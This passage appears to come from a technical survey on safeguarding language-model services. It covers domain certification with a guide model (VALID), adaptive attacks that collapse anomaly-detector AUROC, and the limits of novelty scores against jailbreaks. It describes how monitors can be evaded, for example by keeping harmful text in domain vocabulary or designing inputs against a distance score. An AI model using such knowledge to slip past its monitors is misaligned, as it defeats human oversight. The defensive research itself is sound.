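A language-model service can instead apply the guarantee to the model's output. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for services with a narrow purpose, such as a health-advice chatbot. Its method, VALID, uses a second "guide" model that is trained only on text from the service's domain and never sees the prompt.

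1. The general model L writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The guide G computes the probability of y by itself.
3. The system accepts y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most k times the number of tokens in y.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

For every possible prompt, the probability that the system returns a particular response of N tokens is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

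The bound follows from the acceptance rule. In each attempt, the system can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it makes at most T attempts.

Suppose k = 2 and the general model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. The system accepts the response if the guide gives each token 0.05, a log ratio of 1 per token, and rejects it if the guide gives each token 0.01, a log ratio of 3.3 per token. In the second case, if the response has 100 tokens and T = 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for any prompt, whereas the general model alone would write the response with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

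This is stronger protection than a novelty score on the prompt, because no wording of the prompt can change G(y). But the bound applies to each exact response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. If there are a million forbidden responses, each with probability 10⁻⁹, about one request in a thousand could produce one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all forbidden responses, and they use a finite sample instead.

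Harmful text can also fall within the region that the guide accepts. A health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose uses the vocabulary of its domain, so the guide may assign the sentence a fairly high probability. Without the prompt, the guide also can't be used to determine whether a dose that is safe for an adult was meant for a child.

### Testing against adapted inputs

Unless a detector's robustness has been proven, the evidence for it depends on how thoroughly people have searched for inputs that defeat the detector. Meinke and colleagues re-examined two published defences, ACET and ATOM, and found them much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. In retrained versions, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.993 to 0.046 for ACET and from 0.944 to 0.241 for ATOM.

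*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports results for a defended detector on images of industrial products. Its AUROC was 0.977 on unaltered images, 0.782 under the simplest test and 0.671 under a test adapted to every part of the defence. The simplest test alone would therefore have overstated the detector's remaining performance by 0.11.

Stoica and colleagues also tried a test adapted to ROSS, but it was weaker than the standard test, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They attribute this to noisy estimates used in the adapted search. A tester who knows the whole detector can always reuse the inputs that worked in the standard test, so the best adapted test must be at least as strong. The search was therefore incomplete, and the AUROCs in the table above are upper limits on worst-case performance.

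Tests of a monitor should use the deployed system's threshold and count the harmful inputs that neither the harm score nor the novelty score flags.

### Accidental novelty

A novelty score can still be useful against inputs that nobody designed to pass it. A new language, a failed function call or an unfamiliar file format may change the activations in many directions. The operator can hold out known examples of such inputs, measure recall at the working threshold and expect similar results on similar inputs. The conformal limit on false alarms also applies as long as ordinary traffic stays exchangeable with the calibration set.

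In MOOD, Feng and colleagues took or generated their jailbreaks from earlier work on getting past a chatbot's refusals, so the attacks weren't designed to avoid a distance score. The gain in recall on these jailbreaks is evidence about attackers who don't know or care about the novelty score, and it could be much smaller against attackers who do.

A low novelty score should therefore never count as evidence that an input is harmless. This is another reason to give the harm and novelty scores separate thresholds instead of adding them together.
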